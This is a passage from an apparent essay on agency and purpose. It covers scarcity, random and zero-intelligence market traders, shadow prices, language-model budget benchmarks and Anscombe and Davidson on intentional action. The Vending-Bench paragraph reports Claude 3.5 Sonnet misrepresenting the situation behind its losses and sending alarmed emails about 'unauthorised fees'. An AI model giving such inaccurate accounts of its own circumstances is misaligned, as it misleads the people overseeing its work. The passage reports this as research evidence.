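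Gershman's formula also has the difficulty that the agent must predict where its own estimates are too low. If it knew by how much, it would already have corrected them. It might learn from experience which kinds of goal tend to turn out better than expected, but Gershman says he has not yet fully worked out the framework as a practical algorithm.

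## Scarcity: a limit in the world or an idea in the agent

An agent that has goals and ranks them may still lack the means to reach them all. Mises held that anything that acts uses scarce means, but the coin-tossing device satisfied the scarcity axioms of formal praxeology merely because its battery had two uses.

An agent can relate to a limit in four ways. The coin-tossing device *faces* a limit because its battery will run out, but the remaining charge does not affect which way it turns. The reflex robot *responds* to its limit by heading for the dock, and the planner *tracks* it with a stored estimate. The reflective robot *understands* that it cannot use the same charge in both rooms. Economists call the best alternative an agent gives up the opportunity cost of its choice.

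Facing a limit takes no ability. Even a robot on mains power can be in only one room at a time, so its time is scarce. If Mises claims only that every actor faces some limit, he is probably right, but we learn very little from this about what goes on inside an actor.

### Random buyers on a budget

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that buyers who merely face a limit can look as if they were weighing up prices. His buyers choose at random among the combinations of goods that use up their income. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, reduces the argument to a line of algebra. If a buyer with income I spends a random share α of it on rice at price p, she gets αI/p kilos. Across many such buyers the average purchase is

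average purchase = (average share × I) / p

which falls as the price rises.

Suppose each buyer has 12 euros for rice and cheese, and that buyers spend half their money on rice on average. At 1 euro a kilo they buy an average of 6 kilos each, and at 2 euros they buy 3. The average purchase falls when the price rises, as expected, but a single buyer's purchase can easily rise. If she happens to spend 20 percent of her money on rice at the low price and 90 percent at the high price, her purchase rises from 2.4 kilos to 5.4.

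Peck points out that this average is also what a buyer with a standard utility function would choose. An observer who saw only the totals could therefore conclude that the crowd carefully trades off rice against cheese, even though nobody in it does.

The essay *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) concludes that it doesn't matter how individuals decide, or whether they make decisions at all, so long as they have budgets. That goes slightly too far, because Peck's formula assumes that the average share of the budget spent on a good stays the same when its price changes. If buyers spent 40 percent of their money on rice at 1 euro a kilo and 90 percent at 2 euros, the average purchase would rise from 4.8 kilos to 5.4 within the same budget. Becker's result therefore needs both a limit and a way of choosing that does not favour goods because they have become more expensive.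 Random choice meets the second condition without any purpose or valuation.

Becker's buyers take prices as given. According to Econlib, an economics website, Israel Kirzner objected in 1962 that not everyone in a market can do this, and that at least some traders must act purposefully for the market to reach equilibrium, the price at which supply matches demand.

### Traders who bid at random

Three decades later, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder let random programs set the prices. *The Importance of Structural Rationality* (Sunder, 2022) recounts that Sunder had started a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University after the 1987 stock market crash. His students wrote trading programs and wanted one of his to compete against, so he and Gode gave them a one-line strategy that picked prices at random. When a market made up entirely of such programs did about as well as one made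 up of people, Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug.

*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) reports the experiment, and Ladley (2012) describes how it worked in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. Each market had 12 traders, divided into buyers and sellers. A buyer had a private value for each unit she could buy and kept the difference between that value and the price. A seller had a private cost for each unit and kept whatever he got above it. They traded in a double auction, in which buyers can post bids and sellers can post asking prices at any time. When a bid equaled or exceeded an asking price, a trade took place at whichever price had been posted first.

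Gode and Sunder ran the auction with three kinds of trader:

- *Unconstrained programs* drew a whole number between 1 and 200 at random and offered it, even if the trade would lose them money.
- *Constrained programs* also drew at random, but a buyer never bid above its value and a seller never asked for less than its cost.
- *Human traders* were graduate students of business.

Neither kind of program remembered anything, learned anything or looked for a better deal. The measure of success was efficiency, the gains that the traders made together as a percentage of the largest gains they could have made. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the averages for five markets with different values and costs:

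| Market | Unconstrained programs | Constrained programs | Human traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| 2 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| 3 | 76.7 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 48.8 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| 5 | 86.0 | 97.1 | 90.2 |

The constrained programs did better than the students in three of the five markets. Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure, regardless of the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning.

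*Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) helps explain the result with a small market. Five buyers value a unit at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The price only moves money from buyer to seller, so the total gain depends on which units change hands. If the three buyers with the highest values buy from the three sellers with the lowest costs, the gain is 24 − 9 = 15. If all ten people trade, it is 30 − 25 = 5, a third of what was possible. Unconstrained programs can easily produce this smaller gain because they will eventually accept any trade.

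The rule against losses doesn't prevent this bad result. The buyer who values a unit at 10 could buy from the seller whose cost is 9, the next buyer from the next seller, and so on, with a gain of 1 each time. The auction makes this unlikely because only the highest bid and the lowest asking price count at any moment, and a program that draws its bids from between 0 and 10 will usually outbid one that draws from between 0 and 2. The buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs therefore tend to trade with each other first.

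The auction's rule for clearing offers is less obvious but matters just as much. After every trade, Gode and Sunder's software deleted all standing offers, so traders who had not yet traded drew new prices. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, repeated the simulation with 200 constrained traders. Average efficiency was 91.0 percent when the software deleted the offers and 49.7 percent when it kept them and each trader drew only one price.

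### A budget, or a reason to refuse

Gode and Sunder called the rule against losses a budget constraint. If that is right, their traders merely face a limit, like Becker's buyers. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that it is wrong:

1. A buyer who brings an amount of money M to the market cannot pay more than M, so the market has a good reason to refuse higher bids.
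2. Gode and Sunder's rule instead prevents a buyer from bidding more than v, the private value of the unit to her.
3. The rule could follow from her budget only if she never brought more money than the unit was worth to her.
4. No market has a reason to insist on that. Nor could it, since it does not know what a unit is worth to her.
5. So the rule describes the trader's own behaviour, which is to refuse any trade that would leave her worse off.

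Economists call this behaviour *individual rationality*. A buyer who has 100 euros and values the unit at 60 can afford to bid 90, but the rule forbids her from bidding more than 60. Because the programs without the rule did much worse, Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that efficiency depends on how traders behave as well as on the auction.

They also deny that prices settle down in the random markets. The typical standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with constrained programs, 1.70 with people, and 1.74 with a program that learned from past bids which prices others were likely to accept. Random prices draw closer together over a trading day as the keenest traders finish and leave, but they scatter again the next morning. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* cites an objection by Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten, who found that the average random price comes close to equilibrium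 only when the supply and demand curves are about equally steep.

Gjerstad and Shachat are right about the rule. The 60 in the example is a stored number that stands for what the unit is worth to the buyer and limits what she bids, so it is a represented value, though a very simple one. Sunder now describes the rule as a weak condition of individual rationality, almost indistinguishable from the constraints the market imposes, but the example of the buyer with 100 euros shows that they can be distinguished.

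"Individual rationality" here only requires comparing two numbers, price and value, and the trader need not be the one who compares them. In a laboratory the experimenter assigns the values and therefore knows them. The auction software could discard every offer that would lose the trader money and make the trader draw again, and the trades would be the same even if the traders held no values themselves. The experiment shows that something must compare price with value for the market to be efficient, but not that the comparison must happen inside the trader.

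The two sides differ less on scarcity than they seem to. In these markets, a high bid for one unit doesn't leave a buyer with less to bid for the next, so no trader has to weigh one use of its money against another. Together the traders distribute scarce goods almost perfectly, even though none of them keeps track of a scarce resource.

### Do agent-based models vindicate Mises?

Economists now build many simulated markets out of individual programs, a method they call agent-based modelling. In his blog post *Agent-based modelling and the vindication of Mises*, Callahan argues that this work supports praxeology. He writes that modellers can get markets, firms and market-clearing prices just by building agents that have a purpose and some idea of how to achieve it, interact with other agents and face scarce resources. He says this is the basis of Mises's theory, which Mises lacked the tools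 to formalise.

If modellers only have to do this, the four conditions are sufficient for a market. Mises needs them to be necessary, and the random agents count against that. Becker's buyers have no purpose and no idea of how to achieve one, but they still buy less when the price rises. Gode and Sunder's unconstrained programs also have no purpose, and they reached 90 percent efficiency in two of five markets.

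Callahan could reply that the constrained programs do have a purpose, since they avoid losses, and that they needed it to match the students. Gjerstad and Shachat's argument gives him some support. But this purpose requires only one comparison, which the auction software could make instead, whereas Mises's actor imagines a better state of affairs and expects to bring it about. All these models include scarcity, but only as a fact about the agents' situation.

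Mises would probably say that random buyers and bidders do not act. In that case, some of the patterns that economists explain by action can arise without it, and a model that reproduces them is poor evidence about what action requires.

### What a represented limit adds

Suppose the planner has 25 units of charge for two tasks. Using x units on the first scores 4√x points and using y units on the second scores 3√y points, so each extra unit given to a task adds fewer points than the one before.

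A little more charge adds 2/√x points per unit on the first task and 1.5/√y on the second. If these rates differ, the robot can do better by moving charge to the task with the higher rate. They are equal when x and y are in the ratio 16 to 9, so the best split of 25 units is 16 for the first task and 9 for the second. The robot then earns 16 points on the first task and 9 on the second, 25 in all, and both rates are 0.5. Economists call this common rate the *shadow price* of charge. It measures how many points per unit a little more charge would add, though nobody pays it. With 26 units instead of 25, the robot could earn about 25.5 points.

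A robot that always spends 64 percent of its charge on the first task does exactly as well, without storing a shadow price or anything about what the tasks are worth. This holds for any amount of charge, because the best ratio with these two formulas is always 16 to 9. But if the first task becomes worthless, the fixed rule still gives it 16 of the 25 units. The remaining 9 earn 9 points on the second task, where all 25 would have earned 15.

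One might expect a robot that stores the shadow price of charge to do better. Suppose a second robot stores a price of 0.5 points per unit of charge and works on each task until another unit would add less than that, while a third recalculates the price whenever something changes.

| Robot | 25 units of charge | 100 units of charge | 25 units, first task worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends 64 percent on the first task | 25 points | 50 points | 9 points |
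| Stores a price of 0.5 and never updates it | 25 points | 25 points | 9 points |
| Recalculates the price | 25 points | 50 points | 15 points |

A represented limit is useful only if the agent keeps it up to date. The robot with the stored price represents how scarce charge was when somebody calculated that price. With 100 units of charge, it still stops after using 25, so it does worse than the fixed rule, which doesn't represent scarcity at all. With 25 units, if the first task becomes worthless, it uses 9 on the second and leaves 16 in the battery.

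The example also suggests a counterpart to the devaluation test. An experimenter could raise the value of the second task from 3√y to 4√y, leave the first task unchanged, and see whether the robot spends less on the first. The best split would then be 12.5 units each. A robot that cuts its spending on the first task is responding to what those units could earn on the second. The experimenter would have to look at the split as well as the score, because the old split of 16 and 9 still earns 28 points, against 28.3 for the best split. As with devaluation, a robot trained on many different values for the second task could pass by habit.

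Even the robot that recalculates need not have the concept of scarcity. It can divide its battery charge between two tasks using formulas that someone gave it for the value of each. It might still be unable to recognize that dividing up an afternoon or a tank of water is the same problem.

### Language models with a budget

Language models can discuss opportunity cost fluently. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, gave them limited means of their own by having them run a simulated vending machine. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock the machine, wrote urgent emails to executives and announced that it was closing the business. The simulation had no option to close, so the fees continued, and the model sent an emergency email about what it called unauthorised fees after termination. It wrote at length about its losses but misrepresented the situation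 that caused them.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger test that requires an agent to divide its means among many uses. Each model received 40,000 yuan and 20 vending machines to run for 180 simulated days. The machines share a warehouse, so a crate sent to one is not available to the others. Deliveries to the warehouse take three days, stock expires, and each day that staff visit a machine costs 35 yuan. The final score was cash plus unexpired stock. Four of the five models, which included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did worse than a program that followed fixed inventory rules.

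The models in AutoVend received a daily report of their cash, stock and recent profits, so they could see their budget and failed for other reasons. Shi and colleagues found that the models had trouble working out which actions were feasible, managing how much money they tied up in stock, and using feedback to improve their policies. The result shows that a system can manage scarce means better than most of these models without being able to describe scarcity. It doesn't show that the models lacked the concept, since people who have it also run shops badly.

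In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether seeing a budget makes a difference to agents. The models answered hard questions by searching the web and opening pages, and could use each of these two tools up to 100 times per question. In one version of the experiment, a counter showed the model after every step how many uses it had made and how many remained. Accuracy was higher with the counter than without it in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions, by between 1.0 and 2.6 percentage points.

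They also varied the limit for one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on one set of questions:

| Limit per tool | Counter shown | Correct answers | Searches per question | Pages opened per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3 percent | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 10.5 percent | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6 percent | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8 percent | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8 cents |

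The model did as well with the counter and a limit of 10 as it had with no counter and a limit of 100, at about two thirds of the cost. When the limit stayed at 10, adding the counter led the model to search slightly more and open nearly twice as many pages. The information therefore changed the model's behavior, making it use more of its allowance.

At a limit of 100, searches were hardly scarce. The model used about 14 on average, and Liu and colleagues report that fewer than 1 question in 100 needed more than 50. For most questions, searches were as plentiful as the air in Rothbard's example, and the counter mainly showed the model that many were left. Without the counter, the model often stopped early, either settling on an answer or giving up.

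Besides the counter, the model received a guideline at the start on how to use its tools at different budget levels, and every update included the instruction to "make the best use of the available resources". Either the guideline or the instruction could have produced part of the improvement. A better test would keep both and show some models a false number. If a model that has 50 searches left but sees "5" becomes more selective, the number itself is affecting its behaviour.

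Saving a means for where it helps most is harder than using up an allowance. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared how well seven models answered questions with and without a tool such as web search, and so identified which searches would have been worthwhile. On one task, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without searching. When it could decide whether to search, it did so on 32 percent of the questions and still scored 0.85. With hindsight, searching on the right 39 percent would have given 0.94, so the model searched nearly as often as it should have, but largely on the wrong questions.

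When the researchers told models what calls cost or set a limit on them, the models responded unevenly and sometimes did worse. Many of them often exceeded the limit, even though they could state it because it was in their instructions. The models also became worse at picking the most useful calls as the budget grew.

Wu and colleagues then trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model needed help with a question. For most models, the classifier was more accurate than the model itself when asked whether it needed help. With searches allowed on 40 percent of the questions, letting the classifier choose the questions raised the score of Google's Gemma 3 from 0.67 to 0.71. The model's activity therefore contained information about where it needed help that its own choices did not fully use. But the comparison favours the classifier, which ranked all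 the questions before any searches were allotted, whereas the researchers counted the model's own searches in order until they reached the limit. A fairer test would let the model see every question before its first search.

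## Whether acting intentionally requires having concepts

Many of the models that searched the web on a budget exceeded their limit even though they could state it. A rat cannot state anything, but it will stop pressing the lever for raisins once it has lost interest in them. If intentional action requires concepts, the rat may not be acting intentionally. The best-known arguments for this requirement draw on the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson.

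The claim that acting intentionally requires concepts has a weak and a strong form. Someone who cleans a room on purpose may need the concept of a clean room, as the weak form holds. The strong form holds that she also needs the general concept of a purpose, which applies equally to cleaning a room, catching a bird and finishing a novel, and showing this would take a further argument.

### Knowing what one is doing

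In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) argues that an action is intentional if we can ask the agent "Why are you doing that?" and expect a reason. In her main example, a man is moving the handle of a pump up and down. If we keep asking why, he can answer that he is pumping water, then that he is filling the tank of a house, and then that he is poisoning the people who live there. Each answer gives a wider description of the same action, and the man acts intentionally under each description.

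When someone is asked why they are doing something, "For no particular reason" counts as an answer, but "I didn't know I was doing that" rejects the question. *Anscombe on the descriptions under which actions are performed* (Carrigan, 2023) quotes a passage in which a man is sawing a plank that belongs to Smith. He may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that he is sawing Smith's plank.

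People usually know what they are doing without watching themselves. Anscombe calls this *practical knowledge* and illustrates it with a man who buys what is on his shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Practical knowledge is like the shopper's list. *Intention*, Thompson's (1998) encyclopedia entry on Anscombe's book, explains that when a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, but the shopper changes what is in the basket.

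From these ideas one can build an argument that action requires concepts:

1. An action is intentional only if the question "Why?" applies to it.
2. The question applies only if the agent knows, without observation, what she is doing.
3. Knowing what one is doing means knowing it under some description.
4. Knowing something under a description takes the concepts used in that description.
5. Therefore an agent that acts intentionally has the concepts used in some description of its action.

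Anscombe accepted the first three premises for human beings, but her remarks about animals show that she would not have accepted the fourth for every agent.

### The carbon copier

Davidson denied that acting intentionally requires knowing what one is doing. He imagined a man who presses hard while writing to make ten legible carbon copies. The man doubts that the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet. If it is, Davidson held, he is making ten copies intentionally without knowing that he is.

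Stathopoulos, in *Knowing Achievements*, defends Anscombe by questioning two assumptions behind the example. One is that nobody can know he is making ten copies without knowing that he will succeed. The other is that people can do such things intentionally without knowing they will succeed. Stathopoulos thinks a defender of Anscombe can resist either assumption. Perhaps the man is only writing hard intentionally, and the ten copies may result, just as a runner intentionally takes part in a race and may win it. Or perhaps anyone who is making ten copies intentionally does know that they will come out. If it is uncertain whether they will, the man resembles a lottery player, who does not win intentionally even when his number is drawn.

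The comparison with a lottery is weak because a lottery player can't influence which number is drawn, while pressing harder makes a tenth carbon copy more likely. A basketball player who makes one long shot in three still scores intentionally when the ball goes in. So Davidson's example seems to refute the claim that we always know we are doing what we intend.

Davidson's carbon-copy example is a much weaker objection to the claim that intentional action requires concepts than to the claim that it requires knowing what one is doing. A man pressing hard as he writes, to make ten carbon copies, may not know that he is making ten, but it is hard to see how he could be trying to if he had no idea what a copy is. Davidson also thought that an agent always knows what it is doing under *some* description, and the man does know that he is writing hard, or at least that he is trying to make copies.

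### A cat, a bird and a sticky twig

The premise that knowledge under a description requires concepts is more vulnerable, and the best examples against it are Anscombe's own. *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It* (Richter 2020) discusses her case of a bird that lands on a twig to peck at seed. Someone has smeared the twig with birdlime, a glue for catching birds. Anscombe says that the bird landed on the twig intentionally but did not land in birdlime intentionally, and that its lack of language makes no difference. We supply these descriptions, and the bird does not have to represent anything like them internally.

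The bird cannot tell us which description is right, so we need another way to know. Martin Gustafsson, one of Anscombe's interpreters, thinks we rely on what is good for birds of that kind. Richter replies that a dog can plainly be trying to eat chocolate, which is poisonous to dogs, and that we can often just see what an animal is trying to do. An experimenter can also check by moving the seed to a clean twig. If the bird follows the seed and ignores a limed twig that has none, it was after the seed.

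Anscombe's defenders have to explain why both animal and human actions are called intentional. If practical knowledge makes human action intentional and animals have none, the word seems to mean two different things. Marcus, in *Anscombe and the Difference Rationality Makes*, answers that animals have practical knowledge too but can't express it. A cat stalking a bird slinks instead of scrambling and stays out of the bird's sight. Marcus argues that the cat does these things in light of the fact that it is stalking, and that nothing can act in light of a fact it does not know. The heart also does one thing in order to do another, pumping blood into an artery to get it to the lungs, but no knowledge guides it.

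The contrast with the heart is helpful, but the cat may not need to know anything about its own action. It could slink because it wants the bird, sees where the bird is and expects a sudden movement to scare it off. The cleaning robot, which plans using a stored target and a map, can also choose a route without storing the fact that it is driving to its dock. Marcus's claim is more plausible for an agent in the middle of a long plan, because that agent has to keep track of which step it has reached.

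In the thesis *From Practical Knowledge to Forms of Life*, Castañón Schroder (2025) also builds an account of animal action on Anscombe's ideas. Castañón Schroder argues that the standard theory, which explains intentional action by separate mental events, cannot explain how we come to ascribe intentions to animals.

Marcus holds that language changes the kind of practical knowledge an agent has. A person can decide today to catch a mouse next week and do nothing about it until then, whereas a cat's intention exists only in what the cat is doing, including waiting and hiding. This difference alone doesn't show much, because a robot with a timer can also store a target for next week. His claim that people decide which ends are *worth* pursuing is more important. Deciding this probably requires thinking about ends as such, but Marcus presents it as something rational agents can do in addition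 to acting intentionally, and he accepts that animals without this power act intentionally.

### Davidson's argument from action to language

Davidson, in *Rational Animals*, reached a much stricter conclusion. He argued there, as he had in an earlier essay called *Thought and Talk*, that only creatures with a language have beliefs, desires or intentions. Applied to action, the argument runs:

1. To act intentionally is to do something because of beliefs and desires that make it reasonable.
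2. Nothing can have one belief without having many others.
3. Nothing can have beliefs without having the concept of belief.
4. Nothing can have the concept of belief without having a language.
5. Therefore only creatures with a language act intentionally.

Davidson knew that we explain what dogs and frogs do by their beliefs and desires, and that this works well, but he argued that it might work equally well for a heat-seeking missile. Someone who knew nothing about missiles could reasonably explain the missile's path by a desire to destroy an airplane, and would still be wrong. Davidson admitted that animals are a harder case, because they behave more flexibly than missiles and we often have no better explanation.

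Harry Frankfurt's essay *The Problem of Action* (1978) challenges the idea that action always depends on beliefs and desires. Frankfurt compares a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs a boy is moving with strings. The legs may move in the same way, but only the walking spider is moving them. It guides its legs, in the sense that it would adjust their movement if something interfered, and it can do this without considering any reasons. Before they can talk, human infants go further and use a means to an end, such as pulling a cloth towards them to get a toy lying on it.

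A defender of Davidson can say that the spider and the infant act *purposefully* but not *intentionally*, because intentional action is action for reasons. This is plausible for the spider but less so for the infant, who pulls the cloth to get the toy and loses interest in the cloth when the toy is beside it. To deny that the infant acts for a reason, the defender must assume that a reason is something the agent could state or think about, and whether intentional action requires this is the question at issue.

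In an example by the philosopher Norman Malcolm, a dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog barks up at the oak. Malcolm says the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson points out that the oak happens to be the oldest tree in sight, and asks whether the dog also thinks the cat went up the oldest tree. The question would have an answer if it were about a person. Davidson adds that to think of something as a tree at all, the dog would need many general beliefs, for instance that trees grow and that they burn.

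The question about the oldest tree can reasonably be answered from the dog's behaviour, which depends on where the cat seemed to go, not on the age of the tree. The dog would bark at the same oak if an older tree stood beside it, but it might leave if it smelled the cat in the maple. Davidson is probably right that "tree" attributes too much to the dog, which may only distinguish things that cats can climb from things that they can't. If so, our sentence describes the dog's belief badly, but that doesn't prove the dog has no belief. Davidson concluded from this only that "there probably can't be much thought without language".

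Davidson's argument rests mainly on the claim that believers need the concept of belief. Suppose a man believes that he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. If he is surprised, he not only changes his belief but is also aware that the earlier one was false, and this awareness is a belief about a belief. Davidson holds that anything with a general stock of beliefs must be open to this kind of surprise.

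Surprise in this sense seems to require the concept of belief, but Davidson gives no argument that every believer must be capable of such surprise. A simpler creature could notice that the coin is missing, stop expecting it and look elsewhere. A reinforcement learner with a value function similarly compares the reward it predicted with the reward it got and corrects its estimate. Davidson would say that such a creature has only learned, or been startled. That may be true of a simple learner, but he needs to show that no creature of this sort has beliefs.

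Davidson also discusses a story by Donald Weiss about Arthur, an intelligent creature from another planet that has grown up alone and has no language. Arthur heats a piece of metal but still can't hammer it into shape. He paces about, sits still for fifteen minutes, then jumps up, builds a much hotter fire and succeeds. Davidson thinks Weiss's telling begs the question, but he agrees that if Arthur was surprised, then Arthur has beliefs and reflects on them. To keep his conclusion, Davidson must deny that Arthur was surprised, even though surprise explains the pause and the new fire well.

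Children are a further problem for Davidson's claim that having beliefs requires the concept of belief. Many three-year-olds can say where they left a toy but fail standard tests of whether they understand that someone else can have a false belief about where it is. It would be odd to conclude that they have no beliefs about the toy. Roskies, in *Davidson's Master Argument*, points out that Davidson also states a weaker version, in which a believer needs only a concept of objective truth. A three-year-old who says "No, not there!" may well have that. But the weaker the requirement, the harder it is to deny that an ape meets it when it searches one box, finds nothing and turns to another. *Roskies' reconstruction of Davidson*, a commentary on her work, suggests that the concept of belief may be important for justifying one's actions without being necessary for having beliefs.

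**Language.** Davidson supports the last premise with an analogy. Someone bolted to the ground could see in which direction an object lay, but could not tell how far away it was without looking from a second position. Similarly, Davidson suggests, a creature gets the idea of how things really are, as opposed to how they seem to it, by comparing its responses to an object with another creature's, and language makes this comparison possible. He admits that he does not know how to prove that there is no other way to get this idea. But a person who is free to walk can take both positions himself, which suggests another way. A creature that sees a straight stick look bent in water, and then feels that it is straight, has also compared two views of one object.

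### Reasons that work in only one context

Hurley (2003), in *Animal action in the space of reasons*, agrees with Davidson that a reason can be the agent's own only if it is connected with other reasons and the agent can make mistakes. But she denies that the agent must be able to combine each of its thoughts with every other, as someone with full conceptual abilities can. In her view, animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where they have reasons to act in one context that they cannot use in others.

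An experiment by the psychologist Sarah Boysen suggests that an animal may be able to act rationally in one context but not in another. A chimpanzee named Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of sweets and then received the other. She kept pointing to the fuller dish, so she got fewer sweets. But Sheba had learned the meaning of some numerals. When Boysen put numerals in the dishes instead of sweets, Sheba pointed to the smaller number and got the larger amount. When the sweets returned, she went back to pointing at the fuller dish.

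When shown numerals, Sheba seems to have pointed to the smaller one to get more sweets, but she failed to do the same with dishes of real sweets. She may have understood the rule in both cases and simply been unable to resist pointing at the larger pile, so the experiment doesn't prove that her reasons were limited to numerals. This doesn't refute Hurley, who needs only to show that an agent *could* have reasons of this limited kind to answer Davidson. An artificial example would be a planner that can divide its battery charge between tasks but can't divide a tank of water.

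Replying to Hurley in *Charting control-space*, Sterelny agrees that many animals are neither full intentional agents nor bundles of habits, but he doubts that everyday notions such as belief and intention are the right ones for describing the animals in between. His caution is also useful for studying machines, because knowing what a system stores and which changes it can respond to is often more informative than knowing whether it "really" intends anything.

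### The concept of a clean room and the concept of an end

Even if the arguments for the requirement succeeded, most of them would not show that an agent needs the concept of an end.

| Consideration | Concepts it could show to be necessary | Does it require the concept of an end? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent knows what it is doing under a description | Those in the description, such as *pump* and *water* | No |
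| A dog cannot think about a tree without general beliefs about trees | *Cat*, *tree* | No |
| Believers can be surprised | *Belief* or *truth* | No |
| Rational agents judge which ends are worth pursuing | *End worth pursuing* | Yes, but only for agents that make such judgements |

An agent can have a goal without having the concept of a goal. A toddler who can't open a box may cry and then try the other side. She needs a goal to keep trying, but she need not think of it as a goal. One might object, extending Davidson's argument from beliefs to goals, that whatever has a goal can be disappointed, and that being disappointed requires awareness that one's goal is unfulfilled, and so requires the concept of a goal. But one can be frustrated without being disappointed in this reflective sense, just as one can be startled without being surprised.

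Anscombe comes closer to the strong requirement. She argues that we can always ask someone who wants a thing what is desirable about it, and keep asking until the answer makes the want intelligible. But "it's fun" is such an answer, and a child who has the concept of fun can give it without having a general concept of an end or a value.

Thomas Aquinas held in the thirteenth century that an animal can be aware of the thing that is its end, but that only a rational being knows it *as* an end and understands how the means are related to it. A defender of the strong requirement can therefore accept that cats, infants and chimpanzees act for a purpose, but argue that only acting in full knowledge of one's purpose, as people do, deserves to be called intentional action.

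This position is consistent, and it identifies a real difference. Someone who recognises her goal as a goal can ask whether to give it up, explain it to others or look for a different way to reach it. The position also accounts for actions people perform without thinking, such as changing gear, because a driver has the relevant concepts even when she isn't using them. But it makes the requirement true by reserving the word "intentional" for agents that have these concepts. We would still need another word to distinguish a cat stalking a bird from a cat being carried across the room, and most of what philosophers and engineers want to know about action concerns that difference.

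### Whether language models have the concepts

A cat pursues ends without having words for them. Language models use the words "purpose", "value" and "scarcity" competently, but the question is whether they have the concepts and act on them.

A language model's conversation can't settle whether it grasps the difference between what it believes and what is true, although Davidson's argument against dogs having beliefs seems at first to favour such models. He held that linguistic communication is enough to show that a creature grasps this difference, but also that two speakers communicate only if each has the concept of a shared world and correctly takes the other to have it too. We would therefore have to know that a model has this concept before we could say that it communicates in his sense. Davidson explicitly left open whether computers fail to be rational only because of their origin.

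His idea that speakers compare their responses to the same object fits some systems better than others. A model that only continues a text shares little with its reader except the text, while a coding agent and a programmer can both run the same program. If the agent predicts that a test will pass, sees it fail and then revises the parts of its plan that relied on the prediction, it does much of what the man with the missing coin does. Writing "I was wrong" would be weaker evidence, because the phrase is common in its training text.

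In the 2026 version of their paper, Chai and Railton explain that the layers of a network can contain patterns among patterns. On their account, these could correspond to concepts, because they may work like categories and support answers to "What if?" questions. They also report a dispute over whether models can represent what others believe and want. Some studies suggest that large models have developed this ability, while others attribute the models' results to superficial regularities in the tests. The dispute matters for the concept of purpose because anyone who has that concept should be able to recognise purposes in others.

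Competent use of the words "purpose", "value" and "scarcity" is better evidence that a model has the concepts than it would be for many other words. Having the concept of red may require seeing something red, but having the concept of scarcity consists largely in knowing what follows from it: that using a thing here leaves less of it for use elsewhere, that a further supply would help, and that a thing nobody has a use for is not scarce, however little of it there is. We can test for this knowledge by describing situations that are unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data, without using the word "scarcity". For example, we could tell the model that three lighthouse keepers share one pair of dry boots, then ask whether one keeper going out in them leaves the others worse off, whether a second pair would help, and whether the answers change if two of the keepers are asleep until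 morning.

A model that handles many such cases, and applies the same idea to boots, battery charge and an afternoon's time, can do most of what having the concept enables a person to do. Someone who denies that it has the concept because it isn't conscious, or has never wanted dry feet, is relying on a different requirement for having concepts, and that requirement needs its own defence.

### Whether the concepts steer what a model does

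An agent can have a concept without acting on it. An economist who teaches the sunk-cost fallacy may still sit through a terrible film because she has paid for the ticket. Similarly, models that exceed a search budget they can state may still have the concept of scarcity, but their fluent explanations don't show that the concept governs how much they search.

A model's concept of purpose may also have little to do with where its goals come from. Chai and Railton note that people still set most of the goals of AI agents, and that the agents are mainly free to choose subgoals and how to carry out plans. A concept of purpose could still help an agent infer what a user wants from a vague request, or notice that a subgoal no longer serves the task.

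Anscombe's shopping list suggests a test of whether a model's stated reasons guide its actions. Suppose a coding agent writes a plan, and an experimenter secretly changes one step before the agent starts. If the agent carries out the changed step, the plan guides its actions, as the shopper's list does. If it ignores the change and afterwards writes an explanation that fits whatever it did, the explanation is more like the detective's list, which records what the shopper buys. But even an agent that passes this test might follow its plan like a recipe, without using the concept of a purpose.

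To test whether a model uses a concept of scarcity when it acts, an experimenter would have to connect the model's words with its actions. She could look for internal activity that occurs when the model reads about water rationing, an overfull calendar and a shortage of flour, but not when the same texts describe plenty. She could then weaken that activity while the model allocates a limited number of searches. If the model allocated them worse but could still count them and answer questions as well as before, this would be good evidence that it uses the same concept in conversation and in action. If nothing changed, the model would probably be managing its searches in some other way, perhaps by a habit learned in training.

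## Whether a programmed purpose can be the machine's own

Suppose a machine meets every requirement discussed so far, in that it stores a target, plans how to reach it, and can think of it as a purpose. Someone may still object that the purpose is not the machine's own, because engineers put it there and only they have anything to lose if the machine fails.

### Norms from the need to keep going

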